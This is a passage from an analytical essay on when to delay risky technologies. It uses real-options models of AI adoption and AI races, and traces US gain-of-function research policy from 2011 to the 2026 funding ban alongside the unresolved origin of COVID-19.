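Other kinds of learning could still justify a delay. Suppose engineers have a chance σ of developing a safeguard in the first period that would cut the possible loss from 60 to 10. Deploying the technology with the safeguard would be worth 10 − 3 = 7, so holding back is worth 7σ. An equal chance of learning whether the technology is dangerous would be worth the same, even though the safeguard leaves that question unanswered. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) make a similar point about AI in *Technology Speed Limits*, where a slower pace could give researchers time to develop safety methods and governments time to build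 institutions.

A government might also learn what benefits a restriction would prevent. It could commission a study of whether a class of virus experiments has led to vaccines, and use the result to decide whether to ban those experiments. Better accident reports would improve estimates of today's hazard rate. Neither requires knowing anything more about Wuhan.

But time alone doesn't answer most questions, so a delay is useful only if somebody investigates. In the example, doubling λ from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the value of waiting from 1.4 to 2.8, which is enough to change the decision. People who propose a delay should be able to explain what they expect to learn, who will find out and roughly how long that will take. If they can't, the government has no good way to tell a useful pause from an indefinite one.

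### Harm and regulation can both be hard to reverse

The example assumes that the government will lift its restriction as soon as researchers find the technology safe. If it never would, holding back doesn't preserve the option to deploy later. Suppose λ is 0.5, so that holding back is worth 3.5. If there is only an even chance that the legislature would lift the restriction after a finding of safety, the value of holding back falls to 1.75, and deploying now is better.

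Regulation often outlasts its purpose. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. They also argue that excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing pollution from other power sources. Changing a law is also slow. The US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

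Technology can be just as hard to withdraw. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that once schools use AI language models widely, going back may be impossible even if the models turn out to harm learning. Companies can more easily change a model that runs on their own servers. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, describes AI companies' releases as a mix of frequent, reversible patches and rarer changes that are harder to undo. But if a foreign government steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, the developer can't recall them.

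A decision not to regulate can also close off options. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock argue that such a ban would have been hard to repeal and that Congress was unlikely to pass much legislation of its own to replace the state laws.

The size of a possible mistake matters, as well as whether the harm or law could be reversed. An unnecessary reporting rule wastes some staff time every year until somebody repeals it. An unnecessary ban on vaccine research could cause many deaths, as could a pandemic that better rules would have prevented. An expiry date would make a restriction easier to reverse, because the restriction would lapse unless legislators acted to keep it.

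### Wait to legislate, or prepare first?

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, uses real options to argue against passing AI bills early. Rinehart thinks that when technology moves faster than the law, the best response is often to wait, because legislators who rush to catch up will probably regulate the wrong things. A regulator that holds its authority in reserve has a "regulatory real option", and passing a rule now gives up some of that option's value.

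The essay's other main argument is that the United States already has a lot of AI law. Rinehart counts more than 500 relevant federal regulations, standards and other documents, in addition to court cases, consumer protection and the power to recall products. Rinehart thinks rushed state laws are a poor response to speculative risks, which should be handled at the federal level, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention".

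This is a good argument against detailed rules for problems that nobody yet understands. If a chatbot gives bad financial advice, courts and consumer agencies can deal with the case and legislators can learn from it. The argument is much weaker for catastrophes. According to earlier research cited in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, a real option requires a credible right to act later, a limited downside and a meaningful decision about whether to exercise the option. A legislature that passes few laws may not be able to act in time, and the downside of a pandemic or a loss of control over AI is not limited in this way. Detecting a problem helps only if it happens before the damage and somebody can respond.

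Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, agree with Rinehart that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now. But they want governments to prepare for it, a strategy they call radical optionality. They start from four assumptions:

- AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and might do so within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring or how best to manage them.
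- A technology with such large military uses will need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity to govern it takes years.

The fourth assumption is the main difference from Rinehart's position. Governments have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers. Winter and Bullock argue that if governments begin only once the danger is unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a measured response. They therefore want governments to collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models, hire technical staff and help companies protect their models' weights. They also want definitions that regulators can update. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than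 $6 million on the final training run of its base version.

| | Rinehart | Winter and Bullock |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to respond | Existing law already covers many problems | New staff, powers and tests take years to prepare |
| What is hard to reverse | Badly designed laws | Badly designed laws, broad bans on state regulation and missed chances to prepare |
| What to do now | Rely on existing law and keep new rules in reserve | Build capacity and hold off on heavy restrictions |

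The choice also depends heavily on lead times. Suppose, in the same example, that a dangerous technology gives a warning after the first period, before it does any damage, and that the government then has a chance *a* of withdrawing it in time. Allowing the technology now is worth 2 + 15*a*, which is still only 2 if the government has no chance of reacting in time. If *a* is more than a third, allowing the technology is better than even a delay that is certain to produce an answer. Rinehart's advice makes sense if *a* is already high, while Winter and Bullock's makes more sense if *a* is low but better preparation could raise it. The second situation seems more likely for a fast-moving technology that few officials understand.

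Their case for spending is less convincing. They argue that governments should be willing to devote almost unlimited money and effort, because even a 5 percent chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify it. In the example, even perfect preparation is worth no more than 15. The true stakes may be vastly larger, but an argument that supports nearly every way of preparing doesn't help a government choose among them.

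Libertarians object that a regulator with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that powers to collect information and hire experts are harder to abuse than substantive powers, and that elected officials should supervise the agencies. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) concedes he can't promise that nobody will abuse the new powers or that everyone will agree on when regulation has become necessary. The second problem is serious because a government with the staff and legal power to act may still not act in time if companies and regulators interpret the same warning differently.

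### Models of how fast to adopt AI

Acemoglu and Lensman built a formal model of how quickly society should adopt a technology like AI. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may cause a disaster, after which some of the sectors that switched can't go back. The damage increases with the technology's power. Society learns about the danger only as time passes, and each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, no matter how many sectors have switched.

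The best policy in this model is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example that assumes a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous, an average wait of 20 years for the disaster if one is coming, and a 50 percent chance that a sector using the technology will be stuck with it. The chance that the technology is disastrous then falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8 percent.

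Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly. One reason is that it would do more damage in a disaster. Another is that when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay sacrifices relatively little of them, as in the ten-period example above. Companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ between sectors or, where those are impractical, a temporary ban on using the technology in the most dangerous sectors.

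Their result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn by waiting. Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had made the same assumption about wild land, that the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) asks what happens if people learn about AI's harms mainly by using it.

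In the two-period example, suppose that a dangerous technology does harm of 30 in each period of use, that using it always reveals the danger, and that the government can then withdraw it. Deploying now is worth 8, with 1 from the first period and 7 from the second, when the technology stays in use only if it is safe. Waiting reveals nothing and is worth 1. Being able to learn from use raises the highest chance of danger at which the government should deploy from 33 percent to 50 percent.

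If the government can't withdraw the technology, it should be more careful. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of possible uses that people have adopted. With the same numbers, the best share to adopt in the first period is about 58 percent, which is enough to learn a good deal without committing everyone. Gans compares how the two kinds of learning affect early adoption. An optimist here is someone who would adopt the technology on present evidence.

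| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| By testing or waiting | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; no change for pessimists |

The best way to learn about a risk depends on the harm it could cause. Laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, but Gans notes that they can miss effects that appear only when many people change their behaviour, such as students losing motivation because AI can do their assignments. Using the technology is probably the best way to discover such harms, and society can usually recover from them. A release that could cause a pandemic is a very poor way to learn, because the evidence of danger might be the catastrophe itself. Gans mostly has jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity in mind,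 so his argument for faster adoption shouldn't be applied to systems that might escape human control.

Koh and Sanguanmoo include both kinds of learning in one model. They conclude that a regulator should limit how fast a company can scale up a technology and adjust that limit as evidence arrives. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. But if it goes slower than the limit, that is probably because waiting might reveal a danger, and this caution benefits society too. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know everything the company knows. Of the policies they consider, this one gives the best guaranteed result across the ways the company might learn and the preferences it might have. They leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

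### Why rivals may race anyway

A single company or government can benefit from waiting, but a company with a close rival may lose everything if it waits. Standard real-options theory predicts that firms will often delay an uncertain and irreversible investment. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that this prediction fails in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all human cognitive work).

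Tan's model has two rivals. Whoever deploys first pays a cost *I* and, if the system is safe, wins a prize *V*. The probability that it is safe is π. If it isn't, both rivals suffer a loss *D*. In the simplest case, where the loser gets none of the prize, the expected payoffs are

$$\text{first: } \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I \qquad \text{second: } -(1-\pi)D$$

A rival faces the same expected loss from a catastrophe whether it goes first or second, so that loss cancels out of the comparison. Going first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, however severe the catastrophe would be.

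Suppose the system has a 70 percent chance of being safe, costs 7 to deploy and would cause each rival a loss of 60 if it failed. Each rival would rather deploy first than second if the prize is above 10, but deploying first has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is above about 36. Tan calls the range between these two limits the "suicide region". Doubling the possible loss to 120 raises the upper limit to about 61 and leaves the lower limit at 10, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

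A rival that believes its own system is safer than the other's has even more reason to hurry. If each rival thinks the other's system has only a 60 percent chance of being safe, the prize needed to make going first worthwhile falls from 10 to about 1.4. Tan therefore expects that a limited AI disaster wouldn't slow the race by itself and might speed it up. Such a disaster would help only if it led governments to change the rivals' incentives. This is a serious problem for any policy that relies on companies to slow down after a warning.

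However, the argument only compares going first with going second and leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. With a prize of 20, going first is worth −11 and going second is worth −18, but if both rivals hold back, they each get zero. A rival who trusts the other to hold back should hold back too. A 2025 RAND study that Tan discusses found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from unsafe AI is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the study describes rivals who have not yet started racing, while today's rivals already expect each other to speed up. So the disagreement is largely about whether each side can come to believe that the other will stop.

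Inspections could help create that trust, though Tan warns that they might also trigger a final sprint if they showed that one side was about to succeed. Tan also proposes sharing the prize and making developers deposit money that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. With the numbers above, the second rival would need about 42 percent of the prize to remove the incentive to deploy too early. The deposit would have to be twice the loss that each rival would suffer in a catastrophe. Tan accepts that this is impossible for a global disaster, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

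Tan suggests that the model also applies to gain-of-function research. The shared risk is similar, but there is less to gain from being first. A laboratory that publishes second loses some prestige and perhaps a grant, whereas Tan assumes that whoever comes second in the AI race loses almost all power. Governments should therefore find it easier to slow dangerous virus research than AI development, at least where the research has no military purpose.

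### How far to trust the models

The models can show that some common arguments don't hold in general. Uncertainty doesn't always favour waiting, because people may learn more by using a technology, and a larger possible catastrophe doesn't always make competitors more careful. The models also show which facts would matter most to a decision, such as whether a government can withdraw a system after finding a fault.

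They can't establish those facts. Acemoglu and Lensman chose a 20 percent chance of disaster by doubling the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, and they acknowledge huge uncertainty about the values their model needs. Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and leaves calculating the value of waiting to future research. Tan's model therefore shows how a race could override caution, but gives little evidence of how strongly it does so in practice.

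Small changes in the assumptions can also reverse the advice. In the original two-period example, if the chance of danger is 25 percent instead of 30, the government should wait only if the chance of an answer is above two in three. If the chance of danger is 35 percent, it should refuse to deploy even if the question will never be answered. Experts disagree about the risks of AI by much more than ten percentage points, so a government can't use this kind of model to decide when to allow a particular system.

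## Biosafety reform while the origin stayed unknown

The American government changed its rules on dangerous pathogen research without knowing where COVID-19 came from. The Biden administration issued a new policy in 2024, and in July 2026 the Trump administration replaced it with one that bans federal funding for some experiments. Views about the origin may still have influenced the 2026 policy, because several of the officials behind it believe that the virus leaked from a laboratory.

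### Reasons to act on both laboratories and animals

At a Senate hearing in June 2024, Senator Mitt Romney asked why people put so much energy into the origin question. Since the virus could have come from a wet market or a lab, he said, the country should clean up wet markets, which sell fresh food and sometimes live animals, and "tighten the labs". Reason's *In Congress, Debate Rages About How To Prevent the Next Lab Leak* reported the exchange and noted that people who call the origin a secondary question are often sceptical or agnostic about a lab leak. The argument doesn't depend on who makes it, though opponents may suspect these people of changing the subject.

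The case for biosafety reform holds even for someone who is certain how COVID-19 began. In *Forget about COVID-19's origins*, Vora (2026) points out that if we knew whether a laboratory or the wildlife trade had caused the last pandemic, the other could still cause the next one. Vora, an epidemiologist who investigated outbreaks for the CDC for nearly a decade, strongly favours the market hypothesis. He still wants international safety standards for laboratories, and he wants research funders and journals to refuse work that doesn't meet them.

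Gostin and Gronvall (2023), in *The Origins of Covid-19*, also think the evidence favours a natural origin, and propose three steps to take whatever the truth is. Governments should keep people and wild animals further apart, through stricter market rules, enforcement of wildlife-trade laws and less deforestation. Laboratories should assess the risks of each site and activity and train their staff properly. Countries should agree on how to oversee gain-of-function research, because it happens around the world and there is no international agreement on which experiments are a problem. All three steps are useful under either hypothesis, but the third only up to a point, because "oversight" can mean anything from an extra form to a ban. Romney's advice to tighten the laboratories also leaves open how strict the rules should be.

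Koblentz, who testified at the 2024 hearing and considers a natural origin most likely, added that the failure to rule out a laboratory origin is itself a sign of weak safety management and Chinese secrecy. Investigators can quickly clear an innocent laboratory if it keeps complete inventories and staff health records and lets outsiders check them. Even people who are sure that the Wuhan institute did nothing wrong therefore have a reason to want better records.

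The journalist David Wallace-Wells asked in 2023 how likely a leak would have to be to justify a public reckoning over laboratory safety. In *We've Been Talking About the Lab-Leak Hypothesis All Wrong*, he suggested 5 percent, or perhaps 1 percent or less, and described the demand to settle the origin first as a "paralyzing standard". A low threshold seems right for a public debate, which has few downsides, but a 1 percent chance wouldn't necessarily justify banning a field of research.

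Wallace-Wells also cites emails from early 2020 in which leading virologists discussed the new virus. One put the odds at 60:40 or 70:30 in favour of an accidental release, and another at 50:50. Most later favoured a natural origin, but people who understood this research had found a leak plausible. That is some evidence that the laboratories were dangerous, whatever happened in Wuhan. It isn't strong evidence of how often they start pandemics, because the virologists were judging a single outbreak, from very little data, in a city with a major coronavirus laboratory.

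### What an answer would still be good for

Investigators sometimes find a cause that points to a specific remedy. Koblentz gives the example of John Snow, who traced an 1854 cholera outbreak in London to one water pump. Removing the handle stopped the outbreak. After investigators identified an army biodefence researcher as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, the United States adopted rules that focused more on threats from laboratory insiders. Knowing how COVID-19 began could likewise show whether wildlife markets, fieldwork or laboratory experiments most need new rules.

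This is a good reason to investigate and to hold back an expensive measure that would help only if one particular explanation of the origin is true, but not to delay training or incident reporting. The amount of detail officials need about an origin also varies. Koblentz argues that for a disease that jumped from animals only once or a few times, officials can usually reduce the risk if they know which species carry it and what brings those species into contact with people, even if nobody finds the animal that infected the first patient.

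Some people want to know COVID-19's origin so that they can hold someone accountable. A government needs to know who carried out a deliberate attack before it can punish them or deter the next attacker, but American intelligence agencies unanimously reject the idea that COVID-19 was a biological weapon. The question here is therefore responsibility for an accident. A government can punish some misconduct without proving that it caused the pandemic. For example, the Biden administration cut off federal money to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that had channelled American grants to the Wuhan institute, because it had failed to report all its experiments or properly supervise its partners there. A claim for compensation for the pandemic itself, however, would depend on the origin.

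Another serious concern is that if China faces no penalty for withholding evidence, other governments will do the same after the next outbreak. But penalties for hiding evidence have different effects from penalties for causing an outbreak. A government that expects punishment only if someone proves a leak has a strong incentive to destroy the proof. If the penalty is for refusing access, it has a reason to open its laboratories, especially if they did not cause the outbreak. Similarly, if stricter rules come only after a proven leak, laboratories that dislike the rules benefit from keeping the evidence unclear. Wallace-Wells mentions a proposal from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, to start an international investigation automatically after a novel outbreak. Koblentz stresses that speed matters because memories fade and people throw samples away.

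The molecular biologist Richard Ebright gave a political reason in his reply to Romney. He said scientists had successfully resisted regulation for two decades, and there would be no political will to impose it until people acknowledged that a laboratory origin was a "very real possibility". This is similar to Scott Alexander's point about coordination, but Ebright's condition doesn't require proof. Belief in a leak may help reformers, but it isn't enough. By early 2023, polls suggested that more than half of Americans already believed in one, yet Wallace-Wells still found little public discussion of laboratory safety.

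### Ten years of rules that left the funders in charge

The dispute over these experiments goes back to 2011, when scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Researchers then voluntarily paused such work while governments considered what to do. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* described the new American rules that followed. After laboratory accidents in 2014, the Obama administration stopped new funding for some gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

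The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. Its director, Francis Collins, said the research helped scientists understand and counter fast-changing pathogens, as The Verge Today (2017) reported. Under a new framework, a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, would weigh the risks and benefits of the most dangerous proposals before the NIH could fund them.

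But the NIH chose which proposals the panel would see, and according to Reason it sent only three. It never sent EcoHealth's work in Wuhan, which had created hybrid SARS-like viruses that could infect human lung cells. Nobody has shown that this work led to COVID-19, but the fact that the panel never saw it is still good evidence that the review system was failing, since its purpose was to have someone outside the NIH examine roughly this kind of experiment. In January 2023 the HHS inspector general also found that the NIH's infectious-disease institute had not adequately supervised the EcoHealth grant.

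Researchers could also avoid federal review by using private funding. In 2022 Boston University created a hybrid coronavirus without such a review. According to Koblentz, the university considered the experiment exempt because it was privately funded, although the laboratory also received NIH grants.

A federal advisory board proposed broader oversight in January 2023, and in May 2024 the White House issued a new policy that combined the rules on pathogens that could cause a pandemic with those on dual-use research, whose results could also help someone make a weapon. Koblentz says the number of pathogens and toxins under dual-use oversight rose from 14 to about 95. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a copy of a report in *Science*, attributed the changes to the pandemic and concern about American-funded experiments in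 Wuhan. So an unproven suspicion had already helped bring about reform under an administration that took no position on the origin.

The final rules were narrower than the board's proposal, which many virologists had opposed. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, whose risk estimates had helped start the debate, gave them an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the new rules were much clearer than the old ones, but he was disappointed by how little the public would learn about risky projects. The rules also left researchers and funding agencies to decide which experiments needed extra review.

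| Year | Measure | Who identified the risky projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Pause in new funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS | Mainly the NIH |
| 2017 | Funding resumes, with a departmental panel for the riskiest proposals | Mainly the NIH |
| 2024 | Longer list of pathogens and clearer criteria for review | Researchers, their institutions and funding agencies |
| 2025 | Suspension of suspect projects until new rules are ready | NIH staff and other funders |
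| 2026 | Funding ban, with a government-wide board for borderline proposals | Researchers and institutions first, then agencies, with possible audits |

### A quick suspension and a late policy

The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" and the White House science office to write new rules within 120 days. At the signing Jay Bhattacharya, the new NIH director, said this research does not protect people from pandemics and could cause one by accident.

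Two days after the order, the NIH stopped considering new grants for such work, and in July it suspended 40 existing projects. Few people liked the list. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) reports that it contained almost no virology and many projects on bacteria and fungi that posed little danger to the public. About half of the projects concerned tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic.

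Ebright accused NIH staff of sabotaging the order by leaving out obvious virus projects. Officials might also have produced such a list by mistake because the definition was unclear. In either case, the government was certain that this research was dangerous but suspended many of the wrong projects.

The new rules were due on 2 September 2025, and the White House missed that deadline by almost eleven months. It had also missed an August deadline for rules on synthetic DNA and RNA. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who advised the NIH on the policy until it let him go that August, saw no practical reason for the delay. He said officials were arguing over how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. Britschgi suggests the people in charge may have had other priorities.

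### What the 2026 policy bans

The White House released the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 28 July. It bans federal funding for research that meets two conditions. First, the work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of these outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening useful immune responses to it or the effect of a vaccine
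- making it resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The first outcome includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules.

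Second, the work must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, or heavy agricultural losses. Earlier policies relied largely on lists of pathogens, but this one covers any microorganism that can harm a living thing, so much depends on the second condition. A scientist who grows drug-resistant bacteria to learn how resistance develops clearly achieves one of the seven outcomes. Whether the government can fund the work depends on how much damage those bacteria might do outside the laboratory, which the scientist has to judge in advance.

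The government can still fund work that only "could potentially" lead to one of these outcomes, after a review confirms that it won't become dangerous gain-of-function research. Work that poses a "substantial risk" of such an outcome is banned, and the line between the two categories is hard to draw.

The treatment of benefits is also ambiguous. The opening paragraph says that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition tells reviewers to weigh the possible contribution to vaccines and treatments against the harm. Reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the ban exempts valuable work.

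The policy also bans federal funding for any life sciences research in a "country of concern", however safe the experiment. For other foreign projects, agencies must check that the institution meets American safety standards.

### Review, penalties and gaps

A researcher who applies for federal money must first state in writing whether the project could fall under the ban. If it might, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution analyse its risks and benefits and plan changes to keep it within the rules. The funding agency then sends the proposal to a single review board for the whole government, which should make a recommendation within 90 days, and the agency decides. In a declared health emergency, or when a project is critical to national security, officials can ask for a faster review if the benefits exceed the risks.

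If funded work unexpectedly seems to fall under the restrictions, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. Institutions must also agree that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, so a false statement could lead to a fraud lawsuit.

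These measures address the weakness of the 2017 framework, under which the panel saw only what the NIH sent it. The new board can audit up to 25 percent of the statements in which researchers report no dangerous work, but it does not have to audit any. The board's independence is also limited, because funding agencies set it up and its members include government officials. Britschgi notes that a body fully outside the funding department would require an act of Congress.

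Private funding remains the largest gap. An institution that receives federal life-sciences money must assess all its research in the field and report dangerous privately funded work once a year, but the policy doesn't forbid that work. If an experiment like Boston University's in 2022 met the definition, the university would now have to report it but could still do it. The policy strongly encourages a company with no federal funding to adopt similar procedures but doesn't require it to, though refusing could count against the company if it later applies for federal money. According to another footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take new legislation.

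The ban also does not cover purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make the agent. The White House plans to set up a group to monitor how AI and biology are converging, which is much weaker than review.

### Who supported it and who objected

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) called the policy the first explicit federal prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said in an HHS statement that the government has a duty to protect Americans and shouldn't fund research that could put them at risk. ASPR, the federal preparedness office, describes the policy in its summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk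 Life Sciences Research*, as a single, clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones.

Many scientists found the policy far from clear. Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that agencies could apply it in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall thought its purpose was to discourage infectious-disease research in general. Both support some regulation, and Gronvall had called in 2023 for appropriate oversight of the same research, so it is hard to dismiss these complaints as scientists protecting their own funding.

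The American Society for Microbiology also supports oversight, but it warned that shutting down such broadly defined categories of research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). That would deal with many ordinary accidents, but it wouldn't help with an experiment too dangerous for any laboratory to attempt. The society's objection is more convincing for work such as the suspended tuberculosis projects than for making a deadly bird flu more contagious.

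Hospital infection specialists raised similar concerns in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). Shahbaz Salehi accepted the need for strict safeguards but argued that ending the funding completely would undermine prevention. Brenna Doran asked what specific gap a new oversight committee would fill. The three proposals the NIH sent for review under the old framework are a reasonable answer to Doran. Salehi's objection is harder to answer because nobody has good figures for how much protection the banned research would have provided.

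### How much the belief in a leak mattered

The 2026 policy doesn't mention COVID-19, and someone sure of a natural origin could support much of it. A single review board, audits and penalties for false statements make sense if some experiments are dangerous and the old system missed them. American officials had worried about such experiments since 2011.

The funding ban is harder to justify without a high estimate of the danger. In the invented example with three policies, a ban was the best choice only for someone who thought the high hazard more likely than not. Proof of a leak could raise a sceptic's estimate that far. Britschgi reports that Kennedy and Bhattacharya have asserted that this kind of research created the virus, and that view probably made them more willing to accept a ban. But someone who agreed with Bhattacharya that the research has no protective value could support a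 ban even at a low hazard rate, since little would be lost by stopping it. The case for a ban therefore also depends on the value of the research, which an investigation in Wuhan wouldn't settle.

If the reformers were responding to a leak, they also left out fieldwork, one of the main ways it could have happened. In 2024 Koblentz asked Congress to order national safety standards for scientists who collect samples from wild animals. The 2026 policy sets no such standards and concentrates on what researchers do to a pathogen.

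A separate NIH proposal is a better example of reform that doesn't depend on COVID-19's origin. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes to extend the agency's biosafety guidelines from research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material to all biohazards, while reducing paperwork for low-risk work. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), the new rules would cover natural pathogens that cause human disease, and institutions would have to report every confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection and any incident in a laboratory at the two highest safety levels. Most documented escapes involved pathogens that nobody had made more dangerous, so this proposal fits the accident record better than a ban on gain-of-function work. But it covers only laboratory settings, so it too leaves out fieldwork.

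Politics probably both hastened and delayed reform. The pandemic and the suspicion about Wuhan put pressure on the White House to act in 2024, and Bhattacharya had promised stronger oversight at his confirmation hearing. But Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy in the month it was due to take effect, so nobody could learn how well it worked. The 2026 policy then gave agencies another 120 days, until mid-November, to explain how they would apply it. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the paused projects on hold until the agency's own requirements were ready. Almost four years after the advisory board's proposal, researchers still didn't know exactly what the rules would be.

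The delay didn't make the policy more precise. As soon as the executive order came out, experts complained that it was vague and too broad, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported in 2025. The final policy largely kept the order's wording, and scientists made the same complaint fourteen months later.

The hostility between officials and scientists could also weaken enforcement. The system relies first on researchers to report their own work, and they may be less candid with officials who blame their field for the pandemic. The policy came after the NIH had ended more than 2,500 grants in four months of 2025, according to *HHS to stop funding 'dangerous' life sciences research* in Becker's Hospital Review. Those terminations gave scientists another reason to see a broad definition as a threat. Audits and penalties can partly make up for this mistrust, but an auditor may easily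 miss an experiment that nobody has described properly.

The American record shows that a government can tighten its rules without settling the origin. It also gives some support to Ebright's view that stronger measures require people to take a leak seriously, since the administration that imposed the funding ban took one seriously. But that administration also distrusted the NIH and wanted to restrict research ties with China, and these motives can't be separated using one country's history. The record also doesn't show whether any of the policies prevented an accident, because the rules changed too often and official counts of infections were too incomplete for a useful comparison of accident rates before and after.

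American funding rules also have limited reach abroad. Patnaik (2026), in *Beyond Fauci*, introduces an analysis by Nishant Sirohi, who asks whether holding one scientist accountable can make research safer, and argues that political theatre is bad for biosecurity. Oversight remains mostly national and fragmented. In early November 2026, countries were negotiating at the WHO over how to share pathogen samples and the resulting benefits, but had not yet worked out specific language on biosecurity.

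### Animal spillover received less attention

If American policy had really followed Romney's advice, controls on the wildlife trade would have tightened alongside those on laboratories. Vora describes very weak controls. Importers have legally brought nearly 3 billion wild animals into the United States over the past 20 years. Officials rarely screen the animals for disease, and companies can often vouch for their health themselves. Crowding, poor hygiene and the mixing of species make it easier for viruses to spread and adapt to new hosts.

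The United States had a clear warning in 2003, when more than 70 people across the Midwest caught an illness resembling smallpox. Investigators traced it to animals imported from Ghana as exotic pets, some of which carried the mpox virus. The government banned imports of African rodents but, Vora says, did little else. He proposes allowing imports of only a short list of species that pose minimal risk to public health.

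This is one advocate's account, and it doesn't cover everything governments have done about farms, markets or disease monitoring. But it describes a large and continuing gap, while the White House has twice rewritten the rules on pathogen research since 2024. The lab-leak dispute can't be the only explanation, since controls on wildlife imports were weak long before 2020. Vora suggests another explanation, which is that people can often blame a laboratory accident on particular individuals, whereas responsibility for spillover is spread among farmers, traders, pet owners and everyone who benefits from cleared land.

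Funding and politics have also hindered other measures against natural outbreaks. In his 2024 testimony, Koblentz asked Congress to fund disease monitoring and renew the main law on pandemic preparedness. He also described American dairy farmers who resisted testing their herds for bird flu because a positive result could restrict their trade. A similar incentive to conceal, on a larger scale, makes the origin of COVID-19 so hard to establish.

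The 2026 policy could make spillover harder to study. If China is on the list of countries of concern, federal agencies can't fund life sciences research there, which would rule out American grants for sampling the farms and wildlife suppliers that nobody has thoroughly investigated. A government certain of a leak might see little loss in that, but one that still considered both origins possible would be giving up a way to prevent the next pandemic and perhaps to learn how the last one began.

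## Where experts on AI disagree, and which measures suit both sides

American officials rewrote their rules for pathogen laboratories without agreeing on what had happened in Wuhan, but they could study past laboratory escapes. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so estimates of the danger depend heavily on argument. People who have heard the same arguments can still give estimates that differ by more than a factor of 100. Even so, some of them support many of the same policies.

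### Eight weeks of argument and very little movement

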